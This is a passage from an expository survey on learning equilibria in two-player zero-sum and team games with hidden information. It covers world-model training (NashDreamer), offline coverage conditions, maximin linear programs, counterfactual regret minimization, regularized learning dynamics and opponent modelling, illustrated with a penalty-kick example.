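Solving a game backwards state by state works only if both players can see the state. A poker player cannot tell apart states that differ only in the opponent's cards, so they have to use the same strategy in all of them. The probability of each of those states depends on the opponent's bets so far, and therefore on the opponent's strategy.

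*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) addresses two-player zero-sum games of this kind. Its system learns a world model, a neural network that predicts how a game unfolds, and trains its strategies partly on games that the model generates. The system therefore needs to play the actual game less, which helps in applications such as simulated cyber defence, where playing can take a lot of resources.

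They argue that such a model requires central training, because a learner that doesn't see the opponent's actions cannot separate the rules of the game from the opponent's habits. They call this "policy-physics entanglement". Chen and colleagues found the same confusion in payoff estimates, and here it extends to transitions. For example, a separately trained model of Battleship might learn where past opponents tended to place their ships as if this were a rule of the game. A new opponent with a different layout would then contradict its predictions, and a strong one could choose actions that the model predicts badly. A learner that sees both players' actions avoids this problem. In rock-paper-scissors, nine plays, one for each pair of moves, are enough to fill in the whole payoff table.

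NashDreamer has four kinds of component, which receive different information:

| Component | Information it receives | Needed at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Central world model | Both players' actions and observations | No |
| Information model, one per player | That player's own actions and observations | Yes |
| Actor, one per player | That player's information summary and legal moves | Yes |
| Critic | Both players' information summaries | No |

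The central model keeps a memory, which it updates with each joint action. It also uses a random code to represent chance events, such as the deal of a card. During training, an encoder derives the code from both players' observations. A separate predictor learns to produce the code without those observations, so that the model can later generate games by itself. From the memory and the code, the model predicts the payoff, whether the game is over, the legal moves and what each player observes.

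Each information model compresses one player's history into a summary. Training requires the two summaries together to reproduce the central state, and each one alone to reproduce its player's latest observation and action. If one player could see everything, that player's summary could by itself meet the first requirement, so without the second requirement the other player's summary could be useless.

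At each step of an imagined game, both actors choose actions based on their own summaries. The system then advances the central model with the joint action, draws a code from the predictor, and passes each player's predicted observation to that player's information model. Every imagined game starts from the opening, because a position saved halfway through an old game would reflect the strategies used at that time, and the players would form wrong beliefs about what their opponent holds.

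Holeček and Lisý prove that this procedure reaches a Nash equilibrium if the model has the right structure and stays fixed, and if the strategy updates are exact. In practice, the model keeps changing during training, and neural networks only approximate the updates.

### Tests against learning without a model

The most direct test of the argument, by Holeček and Lisý, used rock-paper-scissors with payoffs doubled whenever either player makes one particular move (paper in their main text, scissors in an appendix; the game's structure is the same either way). In equilibrium, each player makes the doubled move one time in five and each of the others two times in five. They trained the central model and a version in which each player's model received only that player's actions and observations.

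Within 100 training steps, both models learned when the game ends and which moves are legal. The central model learned to predict the observations in about 200 steps and the separate model in about 600. The central model's error in predicting payoffs fell to zero, while the separate model's grew during training to about 1.0, in a game where no payoff is larger than 2.

They then compared NashDreamer with model-free learning on five games, using ten training runs per method. For the actors they used two learning rules, RNaD and MMD, which pull each strategy towards a reference strategy to keep learning from going in circles. Three of the games were small enough to calculate the Nash gap exactly:

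- In five-card Goofspiel, where players secretly bid cards for points, NashDreamer with RNaD reached about the same final gap as RNaD alone with much less real play.
- In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where neither player sees the other's marks, it matched RNaD's final result with about a quarter of the real play.
- In Leduc poker, which uses six cards, the default version did worse than RNaD alone.

For two larger games, Holeček and Lisý trained ten opponents against each side of a finished strategy pair and used the most successful one to estimate the gap. A better opponent might gain more, so these figures are lower bounds. The table shows the estimates after 30,000 training steps, with two standard deviations across runs. A replay buffer lets the learner train again on stored games.

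| Method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.732 ± 0.075 | 1.022 ± 0.150 |
| NashDreamer with MMD | 0.763 ± 0.075 | 0.817 ± 0.161 |
| RNaD | 0.356 ± 0.291 | 1.155 ± 0.183 |
| RNaD with replay buffer | 0.499 ± 0.074 | 1.223 ± 0.120 |
| NashDreamer with RNaD | 0.168 ± 0.139 | 1.169 ± 0.256 |

The world model helped the stronger learning rule in each game, RNaD in Goofspiel and MMD in Battleship, but by this stage it made little difference to the weaker one. The saving also applies only to real play. In the three small games, NashDreamer processed roughly ten times as many moves in total as RNaD alone to reach a similar gap, because most of its moves were imagined.

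A smaller estimated gap did not always mean more wins in direct matches. In 13-card Goofspiel, NashDreamer with RNaD had less than half the estimated gap of plain RNaD but won 49.7% of their games. In Battleship, it beat all four other methods despite having the second-largest gap. Beating a particular set of opponents is therefore poor evidence that a strategy will do well against a new one.

### When the model ignores chance

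The failure in Leduc poker comes from how the model represents chance events. Training penalizes the difference between the encoder's code, which is computed from the observations, and the predictor's estimate of that code. If a chance event has many equally likely outcomes, no estimate can be accurate, so even a perfect model incurs a large penalty. The model can avoid the penalty by giving all the outcomes the same code. Its predictions of observations and payoffs then get worse, but not by much if the outcomes change them only slightly.

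Holeček and Lisý call this posterior collapse and prove that it can be the best solution under the training objective. In their example, which has 101 equally likely outcomes, a perfect model has an expected loss of 1.1 × ln 101 ≈ 5.08, while a model that ignores the outcome has a loss of at most 0.94. More training would not correct the mistake, because collapse gives a lower loss.

There are 30 ways to deal one private card to each player in Leduc poker. A model that distinguishes all of them would score ln 30 ≈ 3.4 on the measure that Holeček and Lisý used to detect collapse. The default model scored about 1.5, and its predictions of a player's card were often uncertain. With weaker penalties, the score rose to 2.9 and the strategies became nearly as good as those of RNaD with a replay buffer. But the code consisted of two independent parts with six values each, which allows 36 combinations,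 so the model sometimes gave both players the same card.

Removing the penalty on the encoder altogether prevented the collapse, but the encoder then kept changing its codes faster than the predictor could learn them. At chance events, the predictor put 63% of its probability on outcomes that cannot occur, compared with 7% in the version with weaker penalties. Late in training, the version without the penalty had the worst strategies of the four versions that Holeček and Lisý tried. They leave the problem open. Until someone solves it, a designer cannot assume that a strategy with a small Nash gap in the imagined game also has one in the real game.

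### Whether central training is necessary

Holeček and Lisý's argument that central training is "a mathematical necessity" assumes that a player cannot see the opponent's actions. In many games, though, the players see each other's moves, at least afterwards. An attacker who sees where the keeper went can record both actions and estimate the same payoff matrix as a central learner. Zhang and colleagues note that each player can estimate the model independently in their setting, where the samples include the joint action. An attacker who knows the keepers' habits doesn't need to see their actions, as the earlier calculation with two keepers showed.

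The argument also applies only to learning a model, and a learner can find a good strategy without one. Holeček and Lisý acknowledge that well-tuned model-free methods reach excellent strategies when simulated play is plentiful, and the uncoupled learners that Ito and colleagues analysed approach an equilibrium without a model. The narrower conclusion is that a learner needs data that reveal the joint action to learn the game parameters from play against an opponent with unknown habits, and that central training is usually the easiest way to get those data.

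### What past records must contain

A learner that has only records of past games depends on which joint actions the earlier players tried.

For a single decision-maker, records of the best policy are enough. A cautious learner assumes the worst about everything it hasn't seen and still finds that policy. In a game, records of the equilibrium are not enough, as Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, show with this payoff matrix:

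| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | No records: 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The row player wants a high payoff and the column player a low one. If the missing entry is 0, the equilibrium is row 1 and column 1, with a value of 0.25. If it is 1, the equilibrium is row 2 and column 2, with a value of 0.75. The records contain both pairs, but the learner cannot tell from them which is the equilibrium. Whatever strategies the learner recommends, their Nash gap is at least 0.25 in one of the two games, even with unlimited records of the other three pairs.

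The missing pair matters because it shows what happens when one player leaves the equilibrium. In the first game the row player could switch to row 2, and in the second the column player could switch to column 1. Cui and Du therefore require unilateral coverage: the records must include each player's equilibrium strategy against every strategy of the other player. They prove that no weaker condition on the records is enough. If each player has ten actions and the equilibrium is pure, the records must include 19 of the 100 pairs.

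In the attacker and keeper game, both players use both actions in equilibrium, so records of equilibrium play eventually contain all four pairs of actions. They would not contain the extra shot at the near post, which is worth 0.45 against a keeper who mixes evenly. The attacker couldn't rule out from these records that the shot is worth 0.9.

Cui and Du also give a method that works under unilateral coverage. It goes backwards through the game and builds two payoff matrices at each state. One subtracts a margin of error from every entry and the other adds it, with larger margins for pairs that have fewer records. The row player takes its equilibrium strategy from the low matrix and the column player from the high one, so each prepares for the payoffs least favourable to itself. For a game of H steps, a refined version has a Nash gap of at most order

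√(C × S × A × B × H³/n),

where n is the number of recorded games, once n is large enough. The coefficient C measures coverage. It compares how often a state and joint action occur when one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other plays anything, with how often they occur in the records, and takes the largest such ratio.

If each of the four pairs in the attacker and keeper game makes up a quarter of the records, the largest ratio comes from low shots against a keeper who always stays. The equilibrium attacker shoots low two-thirds of the time, so C is (2/3)/(1/4) = 8/3. If lobs against a keeper who comes out make up only 1% of the records and the other pairs 33% each, C rises to 0.5/0.01 = 50, and the same bound requires about 19 times as many records.

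Caution is still useful when coverage fails. In the example with the missing entry, a row player who assumes the entry is 0 will choose row 1 and get at least 0.25 in either game. In the second game, however, this guarantee is 0.5 below the best one available.

Both methods so far keep a separate margin for each joint action, which requires many records when there are many actions. In *Learning in Structured Multi-agent Systems with Provable Guarantees*, Cui (2025) instead calculates a margin for a whole strategy. In games with several players, the number of records needed then grows with the sum of the players' action counts rather than their product.

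### Records of games with private information

Cui and Du assume that both players see the state. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games Under Unilateral Coverage* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to games such as auctions, in which each bidder knows only their own valuation. The two players each act once, simultaneously. Both see a public context c, such as the item on sale, and player i also sees a private type xᵢ. The auction platform's records contain the context, both types, both actions and the payoff. The strategy learned from these records for player 1 may use only c and x₁, so this is CTDE with records in place of a simulator.

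The method for games with finitely many types and actions has four steps:

1. For each context, count how often each pair of types occurs. These frequencies are the learner's beliefs about what the opponent may know.
2. For each combination of context, types and actions, average the recorded payoffs and subtract √(2ι/N). Here N is the number of records of that combination, and ι is a logarithmic term that depends on the size of the game and the permitted chance of failure.
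3. Raise any result below −1, the lowest possible payoff, to −1. Combinations without records also end up at −1.
4. For each context, use a linear program to find the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff, given these beliefs and lowered payoffs.

In the last step, the opponent may know player 1's strategy but can use only its own type and the context. Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability and enough records, the exploitability of the resulting strategy is at most

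4(1 + κ) √(C × S × A × ι/n).

Here S is the number of combinations of context and types, A is the number of joint actions, and κ grows with the square root of the number of type pairs. The coverage coefficient C is like Cui and Du's, but it is defined for strategies that use only local information. Quadrupling the number of records halves the bound.

The constants are large. For a game with the attacker's payoff matrix, no private types and an equal number of records of each pair, the formula gives about 720,000 records for an exploitability of 0.1 with 95% confidence. The analysis also assumes that the same combination always gives the same payoff, in which case one record of each pair would reveal this matrix completely. The result is therefore more informative about how exploitability falls than about how many records a designer needs. The theorem would also need an extra allowance for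 noise to cover the attacker and keeper game, because a shot that scores three times in four doesn't always give the same payoff.

Private information also changes which records the learner needs. Liu and colleagues construct a game in which each player has one of K equally likely types, with K at least 3. Each player can choose a safe action, which scores 1, or name a type, which scores 2 if it matches the opponent's type and 0 otherwise. The payoff is half the difference between the two scores. A player who can't see the opponent's type scores 2/K on average by guessing, which is less than 1, so both players choose the safe action. If they could see each other's types, both would name them.

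If the recorded players chose the safe action half the time and otherwise named one of the K types at random, each named type appears in the records with probability 1/(2K). The coverage coefficient is then 4K for the game with private information and 4K² for the game without it. With ten types, these are 40 and 400, so the bound for the game with private information requires a tenth as many records, other things being equal.

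Other records reverse the comparison. If the recorded players chose the safe action with probability only 1/(K² + 1), the coefficient is (K² + 1)² with private information and (K² + 1)²/K without it. For ten types, that is 10,201 against about 1,020. Hiding information can therefore help or hurt learning from records, because it changes the equilibrium and the records may or may not contain enough of the new one. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed strategy of one player, the coefficient is the same whether or not the other player can see everything.

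The guarantee covers any strategy the opponent chooses, but it assumes that new opponents have the same mix of private types as those in the records. Bidders from a richer market would break that assumption whatever strategy they used, because the learner took its beliefs about valuations from the earlier bidders.

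## Computing a strategy that holds against any opponent

If a player knows the payoff matrix, it can find a maximin strategy with a linear program, which maximizes one quantity subject to linear constraints. Let A be the matrix, with a row for each of the player's own actions and a column for each of the opponent's. The unknowns are the probability xᵢ of each of the player's actions and the guaranteed payoff v. In the form given by von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, the program maximizes v subject to two conditions:

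- Σᵢ xᵢAᵢⱼ ≥ v for every column j;
- Σᵢ xᵢ = 1, with every xᵢ ≥ 0.

The first condition requires the strategy to earn at least v on average against each of the opponent's actions. If the attacker shoots low with probability x₁ and lobs with probability x₂, the constraints are

0.75x₁ + 0x₂ ≥ v (keeper stays) and 0.25x₁ + x₂ ≥ v (keeper comes out).

The solution is again x₁ = 2/3, x₂ = 1/3 and v = 1/2. Adding half of each constraint gives 0.5(x₁ + x₂) ≥ v, so no strategy can guarantee more than 1/2. The two weights of one half are the keeper's equilibrium probabilities. They solve the dual program, in which the keeper minimizes its maximum probability of conceding a goal. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the two programs have the same optimal value, so every two-player zero-sum game has a value.

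### Why the guarantee needs no model of the opponent

Suppose the opponent plays column j with probability yⱼ. The player's expected payoff is

Σⱼ yⱼ (Σᵢ xᵢAᵢⱼ) ≥ Σⱼ yⱼ v = v.

The sum in brackets is at least v for every column, so any weighted average of these sums is too. The proof makes no assumption about y, so the opponent may know x, learn from earlier rounds or change its strategy every round, as long as it cannot predict the player's current random choice. Over T rounds, the expected total is at least Tv. The proof doesn't use the opponent's payoffs either, so a keeper who cares more about avoiding injury than about saving goals still cannot hold the attacker below 1/2.

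The guarantee is for the expected payoff, so the attacker can still do badly over a few shots. An attacker who plays the maximin strategy for ten shots has about a 5% chance of scoring two goals or fewer. The guarantee also holds only if the matrix includes every action the opponent can take. If the keeper could come halfway out and reduce the chance of scoring to 0.4 for both shots, the attacker's guarantee would fall to 0.4.

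### What errors in the payoffs cost

A learner usually has only an estimate of the payoff matrix, built from plays or records. If every entry is within η of its true value, the maximin strategy of the estimated game has exploitability at most 2η. As in the argument for equal sampling, this is because the strategy's true worst-case payoff is at most η below the value of the estimated game, which is at most η below the value of the true game.

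Suppose the attacker's estimates are as follows, each wrong by 0.05:

| | Keeper stays | Keeper comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Low shot | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Lob | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The program sets 0.05 + 0.65x₁ equal to 0.95 − 0.65x₁, so the attacker shoots low with probability x₁ = 0.692 and the estimated value is 0.5. In the real game, this strategy scores with probability 0.519 against a keeper who stays and 0.481 against one who comes out, so its exploitability is 0.019, below the general bound of 0.1. An attacker who knows only that the errors are at most 0.05 can still be sure of scoring with probability at least 0.45, the estimated value minus 0.05.

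Estimation errors can reduce a strategy's guaranteed value by the full 2η. If one shot scores with probability 0.6 against every keeper and another with probability 0.5, but both are estimated at 0.55, then η is 0.05 and the attacker may choose the worse shot, which lowers the scoring probability by 0.1.

When some entries are less certain than others, the attacker can subtract each entry's margin of error before solving the program, much as Cui and Du do with past records. Suppose the estimate for low shots against a keeper who comes out could be wrong by 0.15 and the others by 0.05. The strategy above would then guarantee only 0.381. Solving the reduced matrix gives a strategy that shoots low with probability 0.643 and guarantees 0.418.

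*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for equilibria with any number of players. In an equilibrium of the estimated game, no player can gain more than 2η in the true game by changing only its own strategy. If the solver is off by γ, the limit is 2η + γ. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) gives the same limit for games with several steps.

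### Counterfactual regret minimization

The linear program becomes impractical for long games with hidden information. A complete strategy specifies an action for every situation, so a matrix with one row per strategy grows exponentially with the number of situations. A more compact version grows only in proportion to the number of game states, but two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has almost 10¹⁸ of them.

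Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) avoids solving the whole game at once. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced it for two-player zero-sum games in which players remember what they have seen and done. It works on information sets, which are groups of positions that a player cannot tell apart, such as all the deals in which the player holds the same cards. In each round of self-play, CFR updates every information set as follows:

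1. For each action, calculate the expected payoff of always taking it there, with all other choices as they are now.
2. Subtract the expected payoff of the current strategy there. Multiply the difference by the probability that the opponent and chance would lead to this information set if the player tried to reach it. Add the result to the action's running total, called its regret.
3. In the next round, choose actions with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets. If no regret is positive, choose uniformly.

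In the longer version of the attacker's game, suppose the keeper rushes out half the time at the start. An attacker who runs on reaches the close-range position with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the keeper then stays 80% of the time, a low shot is worth 0.65, a lob 0.2, and an even mixture of the two 0.425. The low shot's regret rises by 0.6 × 0.225 = 0.135, and the lob's falls by the same amount. If both regret totals started at zero, the attacker would always shoot low from close range in the next round. The calculation leaves out the attacker's own probability of running on, so the attacker keeps learning about the close-range position even while it always shoots early.

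Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets. After T rounds, the average regret per round is at most

Δ × |I| × √|A| / √T,

where Δ is the range of payoffs, |I| the player's number of information sets and |A| its largest number of actions at any of them. If both players' average regrets are below ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. For the original attacker and keeper game, 800 rounds bring the bound on each player's average regret down to 0.05, so the exploitability of the attacker's average strategy is at most 0.1.

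For poker, Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar hands to make a smaller game with 1.65 × 10¹² states. After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the strategy's exploitability in that game was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. By comparison, a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. The general bound was far too loose to predict this result, since it allows a regret of about a thousand times the range of payoffs. The figure of 2.2 covers only opponents who use the same grouping of hands. An opponent who distinguishes hands more finely might gain more, just as the keeper would by coming halfway out.

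Later work removed this restriction. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a CFR variant essentially solved the full game of two-player limit hold'em in 2015. It was the first non-trivial, competitively played game with hidden information to be essentially solved.

### Why the average can be safe when the latest strategy is not

The guarantee for CFR applies to the average of all its strategies. The latest strategy can be much worse, because plain self-play tends to cycle. If the attacker always shoots low, the keeper learns to come out. The attacker then learns to lob, the keeper learns to stay back, and the low shot works again.

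A continuous-time version of this process shows why averaging helps. Let p be the probability of a low shot and q the probability that the keeper stays. The low shot earns the attacker 1.5(q − 1/2) more than the lob, and staying earns the keeper 1.5(2/3 − p) more than coming out. Suppose the players' log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) and log(q/(1 − q)), change at these respective rates. If both players start at even odds, p swings between 0.50 and 0.81 indefinitely, and the attacker's exploitability repeatedly returns to 0.125.

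Both log-odds return to their starting values at the end of each complete cycle, so each has a net change of zero. The averages of q − 1/2 and 2/3 − p over the cycle must therefore be zero. This means q averages 1/2 and p averages 2/3, which is exactly the equilibrium, even though the players never settle there.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that this happens with a large family of learning rules. In any two-player zero-sum game that has an equilibrium using every action, almost every path repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point. The players' average regret still falls in proportion to 1/t, so low regret alone doesn't mean the current strategy is safe. When learning takes finite steps, the strategies may spiral outwards.

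In games with several steps, the average at each position has to weight each strategy by how often it reaches that position. Suppose the attacker always shoots early in one round of training, and would lob if it ever got close. In another round it always runs on and shoots low. A simple average would lob from close range half the time, but the correct average always shoots low there, because the first strategy never reaches that position. The attacker can play the correct average by picking one of its past strategies at random before each game and keeping to it throughout.

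Storing every past strategy is awkward when each is a large neural network, and training a single network to imitate the average adds error. Researchers therefore also look for last-iterate convergence, in which the latest strategy approaches an equilibrium. This can take longer than convergence of the average. For players who see only their own payoffs, Hait and colleagues cite a best possible rate of 1/t^(1/3) for the expected gap of the latest strategies, compared with 1/√t for the average.

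### Penalties that stop the cycling

Regularized methods penalize a strategy for moving away from a reference strategy. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, change player i's payoff for a pair of actions from rᵢ to

rᵢ − α log(πᵢ(aᵢ)/μᵢ(aᵢ)) + α log(π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ)/μ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ)),

where π is a current strategy, μ a reference strategy and α the strength of the penalty. Each player receives the other's penalty, so the game remains zero-sum. Learning rules that would otherwise go in circles now spiral inwards, but towards the equilibrium of the altered game.

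Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) uses a similar penalty and also limits the size of each update. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, give a simple formula for it. For a choice between two actions, with step size β, the update is

new log-odds = (old log-odds + αβ × reference log-odds + β × payoff advantage) / (1 + αβ).

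With α = β = 0.5 and both players starting at even odds, the keeper's advantage from staying is 0.25. The keeper's log-odds of staying rise to 0.125/1.25 = 0.1, so its probability of staying increases to 0.525.

Sokota and colleagues prove that the distance to the altered equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αβ per update if β is no larger than α divided by the square of the largest payoff. A weaker penalty therefore requires smaller steps and slows progress. The table applies their theorem to the attacker and keeper game, using even odds as the reference and the largest steps the theorem allows.

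| Penalty α | Low shot in the altered equilibrium | Exploitability in the real game | Updates that cut the distance by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.110 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.560 | 0.080 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 0.655 | 0.009 | 463 |

*The Harder Path* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which the exploitability of the altered equilibrium is at most proportional to the penalty.

Regularized Nash dynamics (RNaD), which builds on the work of Perolat and colleagues, removes the remaining error by repeatedly solving the altered game and making the solution the new reference. With α = 0.5 and even odds at the start, the attacker's probability of shooting low goes from 0.50 to 0.56, 0.63, 0.69, 0.72 and 0.72 over five repetitions. The two players' combined distance from the real equilibrium, which Perolat and colleagues prove cannot increase, falls from 0.057 to 0.008. The attacker's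 exploitability drops to about 0.02 after three repetitions but is back at about 0.04 after five, because the strategy overshoots 2/3 before settling. A designer who stops early should therefore measure exploitability directly.

Holeček and Lisý point out that RNaD provably reaches a Nash equilibrium, whereas MMD with a fixed reference and penalty remains somewhat exploitable however long it runs. In practice, designers weaken MMD's penalty during training.

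Optimistic methods, which predict the next payoffs from recent ones, converge without a penalty. However, *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) notes that they usually assume exact feedback and get worse when it is noisy. This is a drawback for a learner that samples its games, because sampling makes the feedback noisy.

### Results in games too large to solve exactly

The proofs for RNaD and MMD don't cover the errors of neural networks, so their performance in large games must be tested. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that calculate exact exploitability in five games with millions of information sets. Over 7,000 training runs, they compared MMD, PPO and a PPO variant with RNaD and methods based on CFR, best responses or populations of strategies. None of these more specialized methods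 did better than MMD, PPO and the PPO variant. PPO already limits its updates and can reward random behaviour, so with careful tuning it works much like MMD. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found PPO weak partly because they set this reward too low.

In still larger games, nobody can calculate exploitability, so the evidence comes from matches. Stratego is a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a program that used RNaD to reach the level of human experts.

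*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that starts with a strong penalty and large updates and reduces both during training. It also searches for a better move during play. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. The match is therefore stronger evidence than a win against a fixed program, but twenty games against one person cannot rule out an undiscovered weakness.

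Averaging also helps at this scale. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a strategy game with a partly hidden map, using PPO in plain self-play with a bonus for randomness. They deployed a running average of the network's parameters, which consistently played better than the latest version. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The guarantee for average strategies doesn't apply to this agent, because averaging parameters is not the same as averaging strategies.

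### Several players and payoffs that are not opposed

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's part of any equilibrium is a maximin strategy. This isn't always true when the players' interests partly coincide. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each can swerve left or right. If both swerve to their own left or both to their own right, each gets 1. Otherwise they collide and each gets 0. Both choosing left is an equilibrium worth 1 to each, but a driver who always chooses left gets 0 against one who chooses right. Choosing left or right with equal probability guarantees an expected payoff of 1/2.

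With three players, an equilibrium strategy may not guarantee its expected payoff, even if the payoffs add up to zero. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. If everyone chooses at random, the players are in equilibrium and each expects 0. If two of them instead always show heads, the player still choosing at random is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 per round on average. If only one of them always showed heads, that player would still expect 0.

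The maximin program still gives a valid guarantee in such games. It uses the player's own payoffs and treats all the opponents as one, with a column for each combination of their actions. In the three-player game this guarantee is −1, assuming the other two work together as effectively as possible. The number of columns also grows exponentially with the number of opponents.

Averaging the strategies from self-play is less useful here as well. When players have low regret, their average joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution of joint actions from which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout. In two-player zero-sum games, each player's marginal distribution is a maximin strategy. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that in other games the equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that are always worse than some alternative. *When Is a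 Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) accordingly lists Nash equilibrium among the inadequate targets for learning when payoffs are not opposed.

### Teams that need a shared coin

When teammates share a goal and face a single opponent, their payoffs are opposed to the opponent's, but teammates who act separately may not be able to guarantee as much as a single controller could. Suppose two teammates each choose heads or tails, and an opponent guesses heads or tails. The team wins only if both teammates make the same choice and the opponent guesses the other.

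If the teammates choose heads independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they win with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) against a guess of heads and p₁p₂ against a guess of tails. The product of these two probabilities is p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. The teammates can guarantee 1/4 by each flipping a fair coin. If they instead share one fair coin that the opponent cannot see, they always match and win half the time. No team can guarantee more, because an opponent who guesses at random is right half the time whenever the teammates match. With five teammates, the same argument gives 1/32 for independent choices and still 1/2 for a shared coin.

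Without a shared coin, it also matters who commits to a strategy first. If the opponent does, the team can win with probability at least 1/2, since two teammates who both choose heads win half the time against random guesses. The team can guarantee only 1/4 if it commits first. The minimax theorem therefore fails for independent teammates, and a shared coin restores it by letting the team choose any mixture of joint plans.

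Central training makes it easy to arrange such a coin. The designer can give every agent the same secret list of random numbers, and all of them use the next number on the list in each game. If the number k selects a joint plan with probability wₖ, the team's joint policy becomes

π(a | h) = Σₖ wₖ π₁(a₁ | h₁, k) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ, k).

Each agent still acts on its own history and needs no messages during play, but the agents' actions are now correlated. The numbers must stay secret, because an opponent who knew them would win the guessing game every time, whereas independent coins would still guarantee the agents 1/4. A shared coin is therefore better only if the chance of a leak is below one half.

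The maximin program for finding the best mixture has a row for each joint plan, and even two agents with few choices have far too many plans to list after a few steps. Some optimal mixture uses no more joint plans than the opponent has deterministic strategies, so a solver can begin with a few plans. It solves the small program, searches for the joint plan that does best against the opponent's resulting strategy, and adds that plan to the program. It repeats these steps until no new plan improves the result. Each search is a team problem against a fixed opponent. This is a Dec-POMDP, which is very hard to solve in the worst case.

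CFR has the same difficulty because its proof assumes a player who remembers what it saw and did, and a team whose members see different things resembles a single player who keeps forgetting. Treating the team as one player is safe if all its members see the same things and share their random choices.

Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this simplification for American football, with eleven players on each side, in *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games*. Everyone sees all the movements, but only the attack knows whether it plans to run or throw. Ghimire and colleagues prove that with two possible plans, the attack needs at most two actions at any decision and the defence at most three. Even if movements are divided coarsely, the full game tree would have about 10⁴⁴⁰ branches, yet their method solved ten time steps in under 30 minutes on a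 laptop. In the solution, the attack hides its plan for the first half second.

This simplification seldom applies to card games. In *dou dizhu*, two players with separate hidden hands cooperate against a third. Ataraxos, with a separate copy controlling each partner, beat the best earlier programs at the game, but such matches don't give a lower bound on what the partners would score against an opponent trained to exploit them.

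## Adapting to the opponent during play

The maximin strategy gains nothing from a keeper's bad habits. Against a keeper who stays on the line 80% of the time, always shooting low raises the attacker's chance of scoring from 0.5 to 0.65, but the chance drops to 0.25 if the keeper then switches to always coming out.

The attacker can also move only part of the way from the maximin strategy to the best response. Moving 20% of the way means shooting low with probability 0.733. The attacker then scores with probability 0.53 against the keeper's present habit and 0.45 in the worst case, a gain of 0.03 for a risk of 0.05. A longer move increases the gain and the risk in the same proportion. Against a keeper who stayed 95% of the time, the gain would be 0.045 for the same risk, but in this game the gain can never exceed the risk.

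### Restricted Nash responses

How far to move depends on how much the attacker trusts its model of the keeper. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) represents this trust as the probability w that the opponent must follow the model in a modified game, where it may otherwise play anything. The player's equilibrium strategy in this game, called a restricted Nash response, ranges from a maximin strategy at w = 0 to a best response to the model at w = 1. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response.

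Suppose the model is the keeper who stays 80% of the time. If w is below 5/8, the keeper can use its free choices to lower its overall chance of staying to 1/2, so the attacker should play the maximin strategy. If w is above 5/8, the keeper stays more than half the time even if it comes out whenever it is free to choose, so the attacker should always shoot low. At exactly 5/8, every strategy between these two is a restricted Nash response, including the 20% move.

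Larger games offer better compromises between gain and risk because an opponent's mistakes differ from one situation to the next. Suppose half the attacks come from the left, where the keeper stays 95% of the time, and half from the right, where it stays 60% of the time. Always shooting low gains 0.138 per attack on average and risks 0.25. Doing so only on attacks from the left gains 0.113 and risks 0.125, which is half the risk and 82% of the gain. The restricted Nash response with w = 0.7 is exactly this strategy.

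Johanson and colleagues found the same pattern in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They modelled seven poker programs from records of their play, typically 5 million hands each. For each program, they computed an approximate best response and a restricted Nash response with an exploitability of about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The table shows five of the programs. In each cell, the first number is the winnings against the modelled program, and the second is the average against the other seven programs in the test, one of which was the equilibrium strategy. Both are in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

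| Program modelled | Equilibrium strategy | Best response | Restricted Nash response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 / 59 | 137 / −167 | 85 / 37 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 / 46 | 330 / −63 | 234 / 32 |
| A60 | 93 / 51 | 2,170 / −472 | 582 / 7 |
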